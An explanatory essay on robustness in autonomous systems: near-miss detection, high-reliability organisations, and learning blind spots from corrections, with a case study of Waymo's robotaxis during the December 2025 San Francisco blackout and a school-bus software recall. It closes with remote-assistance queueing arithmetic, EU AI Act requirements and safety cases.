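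Suppose a designer has 12 units of protection to divide between two hazards, which cause 80% and 20% of accidents. The harm from an accident is 100 divided by the units assigned to its hazard. The best split is 8 and 4, with an average harm of $0.8 \times 12.5 + 0.2 \times 25 = 15$, compared with 16.7 for an equal split. If the accident proportions reverse, the average harm rises to 22.5 for the 8 and 4 split and stays at 16.7 for the equal split. Neither split includes protection against a third hazard that the designer did not list.

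Organisations can become fragile too. Dietterich cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats the people who build, operate and regulate a machine as part of the system. Budget cuts and staff reductions tend to reduce such a system's margin of safety, and at present only people detect and correct this.

### Near misses

Near misses can reveal a hazard before it hurts anyone. The easiest kind to detect is a breach of a known margin. If a car has to stay at least 2 metres away from pedestrians, its software can record every time the car comes closer.

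Dietterich gives an example that this check would miss. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way. The car kept the required 2 metres, so it records no problem, although it would have come too close if the pedestrian had not jumped.

To catch such cases, the software has to ask what would have happened otherwise. Let $s_t$ be the situation at time $t$ and $U(s_t)$ its utility. The software goes back $k$ steps, makes a small change to the situation or to an action, and simulates events forward to a new outcome $s'_t$. The event was a near miss if

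$$U(s'_t) \ll U(s_t)$$

In the example, the change is that the pedestrian keeps walking. If the simulated car then passes within 30 centimetres of the pedestrian, the engineers have a near miss to investigate.

In near-miss detection, it is hard to decide which simulated changes count as small. If the simulation may make any pedestrian step off the kerb, almost every drive along a busy street counts as a near miss. The method also needs a causal model of how people react to cars, and that model may be wrong. Dietterich describes near-miss detection as under-studied.

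### High-reliability organisations

For dealing with the unexpected more generally, Dietterich looks to human teams. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied air traffic control, nuclear power plants and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Researchers credit such organisations with five habits:

- They assume that the system has failure modes nobody has seen yet, and treat anomalies and near misses as symptoms.
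- They distrust simple explanations.
- They keep a continuous picture of what is happening.
- They practise detecting, containing and recovering from errors, including by improvising.
- In a crisis, authority passes to whoever can solve the problem, whatever their rank.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic, arguing in 1984 that accidents are inevitable in extremely complex systems. Studies of successful teams cannot show whether he was right, because they do not measure how often teams with the same habits had accidents.

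Dietterich graded the methods an autonomous AI system could use to do the same work. He gave an A for keeping track of the situation, a B for detecting anomalies and near misses, a D for explaining them and an F for improvising solutions. The grades are several years old, and in 2024 he thought foundation models improved detection and diagnosis. He also proposed that nobody should deploy AI without ensuring that the human organisation around it is highly reliable.

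### Learning blind spots from corrections

People can also teach a system where it is likely to fail. Matheson (2019), in *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots*, describes a method by Ramya Ramakrishnan and colleagues at MIT and Microsoft, using the example of a car whose sensors cannot tell an ambulance from a large white car. The method works like this:

1. Train the system in simulation.
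2. Let it act in the real world while a person watches and corrects unacceptable actions.
3. For each situation, as the system perceives it, collect all the "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels.
4. Estimate the probability that the situation is a blind spot, and ask a person for help when it is high.

A majority vote would fail at step 4. If the car correctly drives on beside nine white cars and wrongly does so beside one ambulance, nine of the ten labels are "acceptable" and the vote would miss the blind spot. The researchers instead used the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which estimates how often each label occurs in safe situations and in blind spots. Suppose one situation in ten is a blind spot, and "unacceptable" labels make up 0.5% of labels in safe situations and 10% in blind spots. One "unacceptable" label in ten then raises the probability of a blind spot from 10% to 47%.

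The researchers tested the method only in video games, with a simulated person making the corrections. The method also cannot find a blind spot that the system never encounters while someone is watching. Since the car cannot recognise ambulances, it would have to ask for help beside every large white car until someone fitted a better sensor.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

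Remote assistants answer specific requests, and the car's software can reject their advice. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave this account:

- Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble in the first hours.
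- At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Some cars stood waiting at dark intersections.
- At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service and began to park or recall the cars.
- Cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. In over 96% of these cases they later drove on by themselves, and people had to retrieve the rest.

Some of the stops had other causes, including ordinary congestion.

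Details of the consequences emerged at a city hearing in March 2026. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 cars stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

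There is little sign that a model error was the main cause. The cars had a rule for dark signals, and it worked for hours. Requests for help rose at about sunset, so darkness may have made the cars' software less certain, but Waymo does not mention this in its account. The cars' model did not include the blackout itself, a common cause that made many cars need help at once, although Waymo's engineers knew about power cuts and their procedure had worked in smaller ones.

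The fixes are consistent with this interpretation. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars the missing variable and reduces the number of requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now also triggers an internal alert.

The new variable does not help with other causes of gridlock. On 4 July 2026 several Waymo cars ran out of battery in heavy holiday traffic and had to be towed, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026).

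None of this shows that Waymo's cars are more dangerous overall than human drivers. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) quotes a company figure that the cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco.

### Running out of human help

The blackout shows that simultaneous requests can exhaust human backup, and simple arithmetic shows how. Suppose $N$ cars each drive for $T$ minutes between requests, and each request occupies one of $c$ assistants for $S$ minutes. If all the assistants are busy, the average wait for an assistant is

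$$\frac{NS}{c} - T - S$$

If each request takes an assistant half a minute, a fleet of 800 cars would keep about seven assistants busy in ordinary traffic, when each car makes one request per hour. In a blackout, if each car makes a request after every four minutes of driving, keeping up would take about 89 assistants. The average wait would be 5.5 minutes with 40 assistants and 15.5 minutes with 20.

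Spare remote staff are enough when cars' requests for help are independent, because few arrive at the same time. When requests have a common cause, many can arrive at once and overwhelm the staff. Cars waiting for help can also block others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and that remote staff may struggle to clear such a jam if they treat each car separately.

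Reducing the number of requests can help more than hiring more assistants. If each car needed help only once every 20 minutes, about 20 assistants would be busy. But more cars would then cross dark intersections without the human check that Waymo had introduced out of caution.

The company's hotline for emergency services was overloaded too. KQED reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Starting in July 2026, a 2024 state law requires such lines to connect callers to a person within 30 seconds.

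### A wrong answer about a school bus

In the same month as the blackout, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. This was a model error, since the software represented both the bus and its signals. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cause was an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The software sometimes treated the car as being in the bus's way, and an existing rule against obstructing priority vehicles then made the car move on.

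Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and all affected vehicles had received a fix by 17 November.

Human backup failed in a later case. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, records no crash. The car had asked for help when it should have, so better detection of uncertainty would not have prevented this.

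In November 2026 the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents came after November 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

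### Standards, law and safety cases

ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terms, defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. No system can do this literally, so developers have to decide which circumstances to test.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee and interrupt these systems. Neither article sets a numerical threshold.

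The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these requirements from August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The dates that bind companies are in the latest text of the Act. Cars and trains fall mainly under separate EU approval rules, and lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they revise those rules.

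Engineers often justify a system's safety with a *safety case*, a documented argument that links a claim such as "this train is acceptably safe" to evidence and stated assumptions. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, build one for a driverless regional train. They start from a list of known problems with AI, such as lack of robustness, and break each one into specific conditions, such as fog or heavy rain. For each condition they set a pass-or-fail requirement, then measure and improve the system until it passes. They warn that fixed thresholds for single components can create false confidence in the whole system.

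A method that adds problems to its list only after someone discovers them is too late for the first people affected. A safety case can give some earlier protection by listing effects as well as causes. For a robotaxi service, one requirement could be that remote assistants still answer within 30 seconds when every car in a city requests help at once. Engineers could test that without knowing whether a blackout, a flood or a street festival would cause the surge.
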